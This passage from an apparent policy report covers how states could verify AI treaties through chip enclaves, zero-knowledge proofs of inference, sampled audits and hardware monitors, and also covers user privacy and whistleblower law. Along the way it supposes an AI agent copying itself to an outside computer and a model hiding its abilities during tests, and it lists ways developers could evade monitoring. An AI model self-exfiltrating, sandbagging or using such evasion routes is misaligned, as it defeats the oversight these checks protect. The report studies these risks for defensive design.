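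One fingerprint can also cover many records. The developer takes the fingerprint of each record, then of each pair of fingerprints, and continues until one is left. With a million records this takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The developer can later prove that a record was in the set by showing about 20 fingerprints, without revealing any other record.

In the self-copying example, the developer would file the model's fingerprint with its declaration. The testers' computer would take the fingerprint of the model it received, and the developer would later have to show that the model on sale had the same fingerprint. This would stop the developer from submitting a harmless model for testing and releasing another. But a commitment doesn't show that a record is true, or that the developer has no other models. To establish more, the verifier needs evidence that connects the fingerprint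 to what the chips did.

### Sealed areas of a chip

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a chip that runs agreed code and signs a statement of what it ran. A test inside one would go like this:

1. The developer and the testers read the test program, approve it and note its fingerprint.
2. The chip loads the program into memory that the data centre's operator cannot read. It signs a certificate containing the program's fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer put into the chip.
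3. Both sides check the certificate. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and the testers send their questions the same way.
4. The program runs the test and releases the score with the fingerprint of the model.

The testers learn the score but not the weights, and the developer doesn't learn the questions. Governments that refuse to share their secret tests of weapons knowledge might accept this arrangement. The chip does ordinary computing, so the test takes few more resources than it would elsewhere.

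These tests require both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese ministry, for example, would have to believe that an American company had kept no copies of the keys and left no hidden way in. Anyone who extracted a key could sign false certificates. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of the tests to be available soon on Nvidia's chips, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A state that hosts the data centre could have months of unsupervised access to the hardware.

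Several companies already sell access to AI models that run in sealed areas, so the operator can't read customers' prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that keep the certificates, which let an auditor check later what code ran on a given day. It also reports a setback for sealed areas. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in sealed areas.

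A flaw in the approved code can cause a leak at such a company, as can other software that exposes the prompt before it reaches the sealed area, even if nobody has broken into a chip. A certificate identifies the code that ran, but somebody still has to establish that the code is safe.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The verifier can check it on her own computer without having to trust the developer's chips.

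In many modern proof systems, the developer runs the model and records every intermediate result. Each result must follow from earlier ones and from the committed weights. The developer encodes this record as a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 5x + 2 but with an enormous number of terms, and commits to its values at many points. The verifier asks for the values at a few random points and checks that they obey the rules of the calculation.

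Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials match at relatively few points. If their highest power is one million, they can have the same value at no more than a million points. A verifier who picks one of 2.1 billion possible points at random would miss the difference less than 0.05% of the time. With two independent picks, she would miss it less than once in four million tries. A developer that falsifies one step of the calculation therefore changes the encoded record almost everywhere. Developers also mix random numbers into the record, so the verifier can't learn anything about the weights from the values she sees.

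Developers can pack such a proof into a single file, called a zkSNARK, which anyone can check later. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve, which its staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. With FlashProve, a company commits to a model and then proves that a particular reply came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules that slow AI development.

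The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, the word fragment a model reads or writes in one step. The figures below come from Pogorelec (2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*) and Razzaq (2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

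| Step | Result with one H100 chip and 24 processor cores |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 110 tokens a second, or under four minutes for the batch |
| Proving one request alone | About 17 tokens a second, or one minute |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds, or 21 seconds on a single thread, without an AI chip |
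| Computing time for the proofs | About 70 to 95 times that of ordinary use of the model |

FlashProve is a research prototype that accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a short conversation, but an agent that tries to break into a network may produce hundreds of thousands. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system. A rival state would want to confirm that they match before relying on the code, because an error in the code could let a false proof through.

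A valid proof shows which model answered, but not that the model is safe, that its answer is correct or that the company has no second model elsewhere. For a red line, the main use would be to show that customers receive the same model that evaluators tested, which Pogorelec notes cannot currently be confirmed.

A developer could also prove the result of a test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed combining proofs of a model's answers to a set of questions into one statement that the model achieved a certain score, while keeping its weights secret. The verifier would then know that the score was genuine, but a low score could still come from a model that hid its abilities during the test.

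Razzaq lists another use, in which regulators confirm that chips are serving existing models and not training new ones. The proof would then have to account for the chips' time as well as the replies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) cites an attack that uses a "hollow" model, whose weights require almost no computation. A developer could prove that such a model answered millions of requests while most of its chips did something else.

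Proving times have fallen quickly. In early 2025, a proof took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an article on an Italian technology site. At that speed, 1,024 tokens would take about 43 hours. FlashProve proves 24 times as many tokens in under four minutes, for a model with 50 times as many parameters. However, the older figure is for a single processor core, so much of the difference comes from the hardware, and noze warns against treating such figures as comparable.

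In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reported that existing proof systems still took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposed a lighter kind of proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a researcher at the workshop in May described how the gap between proofs and frontier models had narrowed over two years, and thought that proofs might keep up with these models in the coming years.

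The limit on sequence length may also ease. In August the developers of a system called Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for a sequence of about 16,000 tokens on one H100, with checks that took less than a second, though they used a smaller model with 31 billion parameters. They describe the results as early, and noze points out that they have not named their proof system, so outsiders can't yet judge its security.

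Training takes much more computation than answering a request. If a proof of training also took 70 times the original computing time, the 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need 17 years to prove its 90-day run. Developers would have to prove only a small sample of the work or use another method.

### Auditing a sample

Sampling makes proofs practical for replies too. Suppose a developer has promised to serve only an approved model but secretly answers 1% of requests with a forbidden one. The global body picks 300 replies at random and asks the developer to prove that each came from the approved model. The developer can't produce a valid proof for a forbidden model's reply, so the chance of catching at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), as with the 300 tests for self-copying.

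At the speeds above, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 46 minutes, and the body could check the proofs in an hour and a half. If the developer routinely proved one reply in 1,000 at 95 times the normal cost, it would spend an extra 9.5% on computing (95 ÷ 1,000). It would reach 300 proofs after 300,000 replies, which a large company produces within minutes.

The 95% figure holds only if the developer commits to its replies before it learns which ones the body will check. Otherwise, it could use the approved model to produce new answers to the chosen requests. The developer also has to commit to every reply, because the body can't check one that is missing from the list of committed replies. Customers could help by checking that the replies they received are on the list.

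It must also be impossible for anyone to predict or steer which replies the body checks. Two governments that distrust each other can ensure this by each committing to a secret random number, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the selection. If one side refuses to reveal its number, the audit should count as failed, since that side might otherwise keep cancelling until it got a sample it liked.

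Finally, the check has to detect a breach. This is easy when the breach is a reply from a forbidden model, because the proof fails. If the rule instead banned help with malware, someone would have to judge the content of the replies. If 1% of replies broke the rule and a reviewer recognised only half of those breaches, she would have a 78% chance of finding at least one in 300 replies (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰), and she would have to read users' conversations to do so.

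Sampling works poorly for rare events. If one reply in 100,000 broke the rule, 300 samples would have only a 0.3% chance of catching a breach. The body would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance, which would take 32 days of proving on one H100. A large developer could shorten that by using more chips. But if a single reply can cross a red line, as when a model copies itself to an outside computer, a 95% chance of finding one example afterwards offers little protection. Sampling is better suited to rules that a developer would have to break many times to gain anything.

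### Re-running work in a jointly trusted data centre

A verifier could check a training run by repeating parts of it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example saves a snapshot of its model every hour for 90 days and commits to each of the 2,160 snapshots, along with the code and data for each hour. The verifier picks 22 hours at random. For each one, the developer encrypts the starting snapshot, code and data and sends them to a data centre that both sides trust. The centre repeats the hour's training, compares its result with the next snapshot and reports only whether they match.

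If the developer had falsified 10% of the hours, this check would catch it about 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²²). A centre with 1,000 of the same chips would need about 18 days to do the work. The developer would keep all the other snapshots on its own premises, so the centre would never hold a complete archive of the developer's secrets.

When a verifier re-runs part of the training, its result may differ slightly from the developer's even when the developer is honest. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently, and these small differences grow during training. The verifier must either control the order exactly or allow a margin of error, within which a dishonest developer could try to hide changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses ways to control such differences. It also lists as unsolved the problem that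 a developer might design code or data that pass a partial re-run but conceal the purpose of the training.

This method relies on ordinary computing, so it takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of the same work. The hard part is providing a building where each side believes that the other can't copy the weights or alter the results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues nonetheless make a mutually verified data centre one of the two main parts of their scheme, and discuss placing it on neutral ground. They would let both sides examine its infrastructure and keep only the content of the tests secret.

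Even a perfect match provides no evidence about work that the developer didn't declare, so the verifier has to compare the declared work with independent evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Devices on cables and power supplies

Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, and a device on the cables between them can record that traffic. The developer later declares what job it was running. A trusted computer then repeats part of that job, and if the resulting traffic doesn't match the recording, the chips were doing something other than the declared job.

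*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the traffic into and out of a cluster for later checks. It would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone would still have to judge whether that use was allowed. The design is so far only schematic.

Scher and Thiergart describe a related device that could sit next to each AI chip. A secure processor would take snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it may communicate with. The processor would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

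A device can also prevent training without recording anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Suppose each group may send out one megabyte a second. A group that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs less than half of that. But if several groups trained a trillion-parameter model together, each might have to send two terabytes after every step, which would take 23 days. The inspectors would need to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. However, developers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so the limit would need regular review.

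Power meters are simpler but less precise. Suppose the 20,000 chips use 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 28 megawatts in total. If the verifier can predict the power needed for the declared work only to within 5%, she could miss the equivalent of 1,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a meter would be good enough to enforce that limit. But they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft ban, in only 29 days. A power meter is more useful as a check on other evidence than as proof on its own.

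For both kinds of device, it matters who makes them. The MIRI working paper proposes a system that tries to avoid the need for mutually trusted chips by controlling where information can go. If a computer can send only an agreed answer out of a guarded room, a hidden flaw in its chips can't easily leak the weights. To catch false answers, the system repeats the calculation and cross-checks the results. MIRI intends the system to be quick to install in existing data centres, and to be replaced by zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical.

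### Six approaches and how soon they could work

Baker and colleagues combine these methods with older ones that depend on people. They interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to check rules on any project that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to confirm that declared work happened as described and has the required properties, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere.

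| Approach | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side doesn't trust; some chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power and similar signals, with re-runs of declared work | Fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; trusted computers needed for the re-runs |
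| Programmes for whistleblowers | Simple and almost ready | Depends on how many people know of a breach, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on whether staff can lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Long experience; may need no cooperation | More hostile, and hard for third parties to check |

Each approach could provide substantial assurance on its own if fully developed, but Baker and colleagues recommend using several because they are largely independent. If three independent approaches each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). The benefit shrinks if one weakness affects several of them. For example, a state that secretly controlled a chip factory might corrupt both the AI chips and the devices meant to monitor them.

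The approaches that depend on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until engineers solve several problems, including how to make tamper-proof cases and how to compare a chip's physical layout with its published design. They want governments to fund research, run pilot programmes and invite experts to attack the results. They also warn that verification equipment could concentrate power, particularly if it can switch chips off, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

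Harack and colleagues expect states to be able to verify rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort. They judge that states could already verify that a joint project uses its pooled resources as agreed. For a system to detect and respond to emergencies in data centres, their answer on whether states could verify the agreement changes only from "no" to "maybe" over the five years. For AI-enabled weapons, the prospects for verification remain limited.

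These estimates are less optimistic than they may look, because Harack and colleagues deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that rules will have to cover even secret military uses. But the five years start only when governments begin a serious effort, and states would also have to install verification hardware in their data centres.

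In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools were still not ready for use. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the centres reopen for permitted work, which makes the tools valuable even to governments that care more about their AI industries than about the treaty.

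### Hidden sites and compromised chips

None of the proofs above covers a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, if the owner didn't try to hide them. If the owner did try, outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site at the upper end, like the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

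Tracking chips from the factory is easier than searching for buildings, because only a few companies make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* expects this supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed.

A chip could also prove roughly where it is without revealing anything else. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This works only while the chip's secret key stays inside it, since a party that extracted the key could keep it on a computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. Chips sold before such tracking began would remain a problem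 under either method.

### What repeated questions reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to the question asked, but a series of answers can reveal a figure that the developer meant to keep secret. Suppose the global body may ask any number of times whether a training run used more than a given amount of computing, and the developer proves each "yes" or "no" without showing its records. If the total is known to be below 10²⁶ operations, the body can start by asking about half that amount and halve the remaining range with each question. Ten answers then fix the total to within about 10²³ operations, even if every proof works perfectly.

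The parties could prevent this by writing the permitted questions into the treaty and limiting how often anyone may ask them. They could also add random noise to published totals, as differential privacy does for personal data. Limits on questions are harder to enforce when several states can each ask a few and compare the answers. An outsider can also combine the answers with satellite images or chip sales data, which is the collateral inference described earlier.

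Designers can measure some of this leakage before they build anything. Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that shows how to measure and reduce it in six narrowly defined verification tasks, though he regards this as evidence about those tasks only. A global body could still run the same kind of test on each new question before adding it to the permitted list.

### Checks that need human judgement

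Some red lines depend on facts that no computer can calculate from the developer's files. For example, a biologist may have to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* concludes that, in general, a developer cannot prove the result of such a check while keeping the underlying data secret.

The paper uses the example of a company to explain the reason. The company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test and wants to prove this without revealing the molecule. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, invent perfect results and send exactly the same messages as an honest one. The verifier can expose the cheat only by having the laboratory test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. The mathematical proof treats the test results as random, and it holds even if the verifier has far more time than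 the original tests took. It rules out any method that works for every check of this kind, though some particular checks may still be possible.

The laboratory can solve this problem by signing each result. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds signed results for some molecule and that all of them are passes. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the verifier has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to guard its signing key.

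If a computer can score a test automatically, the developer doesn't need an outside signature, and the result about laboratories is no obstacle. For the question about weapons, the biologist would take the laboratory's place. She would read the model's 300 answers on a secure computer and sign a judgement on each. The developer could then prove to other states that she had found all 300 harmless, without showing them the answers. Those states would still have to trust the biologist, so they would want a say in choosing her.

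## Protecting users, staff and people who report wrongdoing

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights, but it doesn't help when someone has to read the evidence to judge it. Much of that evidence concerns people who have broken no rule, such as users who talked to the model or engineers who worked on it.

### Where personal data enters

Most of the regime's paperwork would be about chips and models, but five kinds of record would contain personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person.

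| Record | Whose data it contains | What could usually replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation attached to an incident notice | The user, and anyone the user wrote about | A description of what the model did |
| Cloud provider's customer records | People who rent chips, with their payments and locations | A list of customers above a set number of chip-hours |
| Logs of banned uses | Everyone whose request a filter flagged | Monthly counts |
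| Notes of staff interviews | The employee, and colleagues she mentions | A finding signed by the interviewer |
| Declaration by an individual or an open-source project | The developer, perhaps with a home address | An identifier, with the name kept by the national authority |

Logs of banned uses would expose the largest number of innocent people. Suppose one conversation in a million breaks a ban, and a filter catches it but also flags one in 10,000 innocent conversations. The filter would flag about 101 conversations per million, and about 100 of them would be innocent.

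Few individuals would file a declaration if the threshold were 10²⁵ operations. If it were 10²², as in MIRI's draft agreement, a small research group with 16 rented chips might need approval, and the register would start to list private individuals.

### What the law would require

Suppose a user in Lyon asks an AI agent to sort her email, and the agent copies itself to an outside computer while doing so. The developer wants to attach the transcript to its incident notice, but the transcript includes her letters to a doctor. Attaching it would have to pass several tests under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

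The developer first needs a *lawful basis*, one of the GDPR's six grounds for processing personal data. Consent is a poor choice because a user who had misused the agent could refuse. A legal duty to report is better, but it has to come from EU law or a member state's law. If developers had only promised to report, they would probably have to show that the user's interests did not outweigh their own. The GDPR also sets stricter conditions for health data, so the reporting law would need specific safeguards for the letters.

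*Necessity* and *minimisation* limit what the developer may send. The global body needs the commands the agent used to leave the machine, and perhaps the request that started it, but not the letters.

The GDPR's *retention* rule forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, but old records might help the body expose a lie. The body could keep the incident notice for ten years but delete the transcript when it closes the case, saving only a digital fingerprint of the transcript to detect altered copies.

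Sending the transcript to the global body would also count as a transfer abroad, because the GDPR treats international organisations much like foreign countries. The European Commission can allow such transfers by deciding that the organisation protects data adequately, or public authorities can sign a binding agreement that gives people enforceable rights. The GDPR also makes an exception for important reasons of public interest, but European regulators don't want exceptions to become routine. Negotiators would therefore need to settle the terms of transfer before the first notice arrives.

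Human-rights law covers more countries but is less precise. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, but China has signed it without ratifying it. The European Convention on Human Rights requires any state interference with privacy to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Unless the AI treaty set its own minimum privacy standard, users' protection would depend heavily on where they lived.

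### A remedy against an immune organisation

International organisations are usually immune from national courts, so that no member can use its judges to control them. If the developer leaked the transcript, the user in Lyon could complain to the French data-protection authority and claim compensation under the GDPR, but a French court would normally have to dismiss her case if the leak came from the global body.

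In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity in a case about workers there, partly because the workers had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. But in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, although the UN had offered them no alternative. So users could not count on the courts to create a remedy that the treaty left out.

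People who think Interpol, the international police organisation, holds wrong or unlawful data about them can apply to an independent commission, whose decisions bind Interpol. A similar commission for AI could read a user's file, order the global body to correct or delete it, and award compensation from a fund that member states finance. Users could apply only if they knew about the file, so the body would have to inform them once the danger and any investigation were over.

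The EU also has a complaints tool for breaches of the AI Act. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, explains that anyone may use it, with or without a professional connection to the company, but complaints cannot be anonymous. A complaint can prompt the AI Office to investigate a system it supervises. The act itself gives the user no right to compensation.

### Why removing names is not enough

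In 2006 the internet company AOL replaced the names of about 650,000 users with numbers and published their searches. Reporters soon identified one user, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Conversations with AI models are longer and often more personal than searches.

Replacing a phone number with a fingerprint is no safer, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers.

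The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the board of European data-protection authorities, sets out three criteria for anonymous data: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or use it to infer something about them. The board adopted the draft on 7 July and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft's more detailed approach, whether data is anonymous depends on who holds it. A list of account numbers and flagged requests might be anonymous to a journalist but not to a national authority that can ask the developer who owns each account.

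Counts can also reveal more than their publisher intended. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the publisher suppresses the high-frustration category because it is too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation.

### Automated summaries of use

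A developer can also have an AI model read conversations and report only general patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system at Anthropic. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, again without private details, and another check removes descriptions that still contain any.

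In a test, Clio reconstructed the topics of almost 20,000 invented conversations with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also checked Clio's output for 5,000 real conversations and found no groups that contained private data. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a global body could afford to ask for such summaries often.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders query it (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the results, mainly descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. An inspector would especially want to see those descriptions, so under a treaty someone other than the developer would have to decide what to remove.

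The evidence on privacy is mixed. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in computing credits to try to identify users from the results of the three studies, and they failed. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system containing invented medical conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, the attackers recovered the medical history from up to 65% of these conversations, with almost no false results.

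Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that wider access for outside researchers makes the attack more practical and that the audit did not consider this danger. Their concern matters more for a treaty than for academic research, because a foreign intelligence service could spend more than $1,000 and might know a lot about its target.

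Automated summaries can also make users look worse than they are. Anthropic found that when a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model names one, however minor. If an inspector asked how each user had tried to misuse the model, the answer would be alarming and largely worthless, so the question should allow "nothing notable" as an answer.

The minimum group size is a more serious limitation for red lines. If three users asked for help with a nerve agent, Clio would drop the group or merge it into a larger one about chemistry.

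### Differential privacy and rare events

Google's Urania replaces Clio's informal safeguards with a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025). Google has since used it to study how people create and edit images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to those of a system without the guarantee. Studies of common uses can therefore remain useful under strong privacy protection.

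Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. A method M provides it at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε = 0.5, adding a user's data can make any result at most about 1.65 times (e^0.5) as likely. An observer therefore learns little about whether the data includes her, whatever he knows from other sources.

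For a count, the usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If each user can add at most one to the count, the scale of the noise is 1/ε, which here is 2. The noise then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 and lies between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time.

Suppose 5,000 users asked for help with malware last month. The published figure will probably be between 4,994 and 5,006, an error of at most 0.12%. If three users' agents crossed a red line, the published figure will probably be between −3 and 9. A reader who knew the true count was either zero or three, and guessed whichever was closer to the published figure, would be wrong about 24% of the time.

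The developer could raise ε to 5, which would cut the standard deviation to about 0.3, small enough to make out a count of three. But e⁵ is about 148, so the privacy guarantee would be very weak. Repeated counts also weaken the guarantee, because their ε values add up. Twelve monthly counts with ε = 0.5 give a total of 6 for a user who might appear in all of them. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the developer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 34 to each month's count.

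Differential privacy hides whether one person is in the data, but a red line may require the global body to find out whether one event took place. Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Noisy counts are good enough to follow trends in common requests, but for rare events the body needs exact numbers, and often a specialist has to read the record.

### Opening a single record

The regime could protect the user by separating what she wrote from who she is:

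1. The developer removes names and account details from the transcript and gives it a case number. An independent official in the user's country, such as a judge, holds the key that links the number to her.
2. The global body's specialists request the transcript in writing. They name the red line and explain why a count or a description would not settle the question.
3. If the official agrees, two specialists read the transcript on a computer that cannot copy it and logs what they open.
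4. They record whether the model crossed the red line, and keep no personal details.
5. The official reveals the user's name only if somebody has to reach her, for example to shut down a running copy of the model. The name goes to the national authority, and the global body doesn't receive it.

In an emergency, the specialists could read first and seek approval within 48 hours. They might still recognise someone from the text, as the AOL case shows, so they would also need a duty of confidentiality, with real penalties for breaching it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see. That would reduce users' exposure somewhat, though a specialist would still have to check any summary that led to an accusation.

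### When safety monitoring becomes surveillance

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reported the arrest of a Florida woman over alleged threats against a sheriff's office. She faces a felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). According to the arrest report, Anthropic's safety systems flagged her conversations with its model Claude, and a human then reviewed them before the police became involved. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. Whether or not the report to the police was justified, the case shows that a conversation can reach the authorities without a treaty.

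Critics could reasonably fear that a treaty would make this routine. To prove that nobody uses models for banned purposes, a government might require developers to store and scan every conversation. It could then add its own categories to the filters, such as extremism or insults to the state. It might also outlaw services that run models in sealed areas of a chip, because their operators cannot read the prompts. Anthropic has used Clio for more than research, including to find and ban a network of accounts that produced spam.

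The treaty could reduce this danger by limiting how the records are used and who can see them. It could state that it creates no duty to store or scan all conversations. Except in cases of imminent threat to life, officials could use a record only to decide whether someone crossed a red line, and courts could not admit it as evidence of anything else. The global body could open individual records but never request them in bulk, and it would publish how many it opened each year. It would also have to refuse a state's request for users' names, even if the state claimed to be investigating a red-line breach.

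These limits would not protect users from their own governments' other powers. Courts can already use stored chatbot conversations as evidence, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The choice of red lines therefore matters more than any safeguard. Inspectors can check a compute limit without reading any conversations and can test a capability with invented ones, but a ban on uses gives them a reason to read what people write. Where possible, a global treaty could restrict computation and capabilities and leave individual misuse to national criminal law.

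### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Staff risk losing their jobs if they tell an inspector the truth, yet some rules, such as the research limits in MIRI's draft agreement, depend partly on their testimony. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the dangers they feared were still legal.

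California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

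The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several weaknesses in the law. Only staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents can safely report a danger that breaks no law, and it is unclear which staff qualify. The danger must also meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The law does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliation, though an employee can also sue.

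California's law does little to keep a whistleblower's identity secret outside the company. The state's Attorney General may forward her report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Officials must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but that provision does not require them to consider her confidentiality.

The EU does better on this point. In November 2025, its AI Office opened a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to an AI company, including contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers and advised on the channel, only three staff members receive the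 reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent to share her identity (*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025). The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and normally to report back within three months.

Protection against retaliation for people who report breaches of the AI Act was due to start in August 2026. It covers people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco whose contract falls outside EU law can still use the reporting channel, but she has to rely on its confidentiality for protection.

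### A channel to the global body

A global body could copy the EU's reporting inbox almost unchanged, but protecting the people who used it would require new national laws. SB 53 does not list international organisations among the recipients of protected reports. Neither does the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792* (2025). The bill covers warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or an employee's own superiors, and offers reinstatement and double back pay to employees who face retaliation. It was still in committee in June 2026.

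Non-disclosure agreements are the easier legal obstacle to remove. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes how these agreements discourage staff from approaching the federal government. A treaty could require states to void any contract clause that prevents people from reporting to the global body.

Disputes would continue over what employees may take with them. Three former OpenAI employees say the company punished them for speaking out about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A former xAI engineer also sued the company this year over a dismissal he attributes to raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, 2026, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*). Outsiders can't settle such cases without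 knowing what the employees disclosed and to whom. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The treaty could protect a worker who describes a breach and says where the evidence is, but not one who copies the model's weights to prove it.

*State-secrets laws* are much harder to overcome. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Few governments would let staff on a secret military project write to a foreign inspector. Governments might accept a narrow exception that let employees report the existence and location of an undeclared training run, but not its purpose. Without that exception, employees could go to a national inspector with security clearance, but this would help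 little if the government itself had ordered the run.

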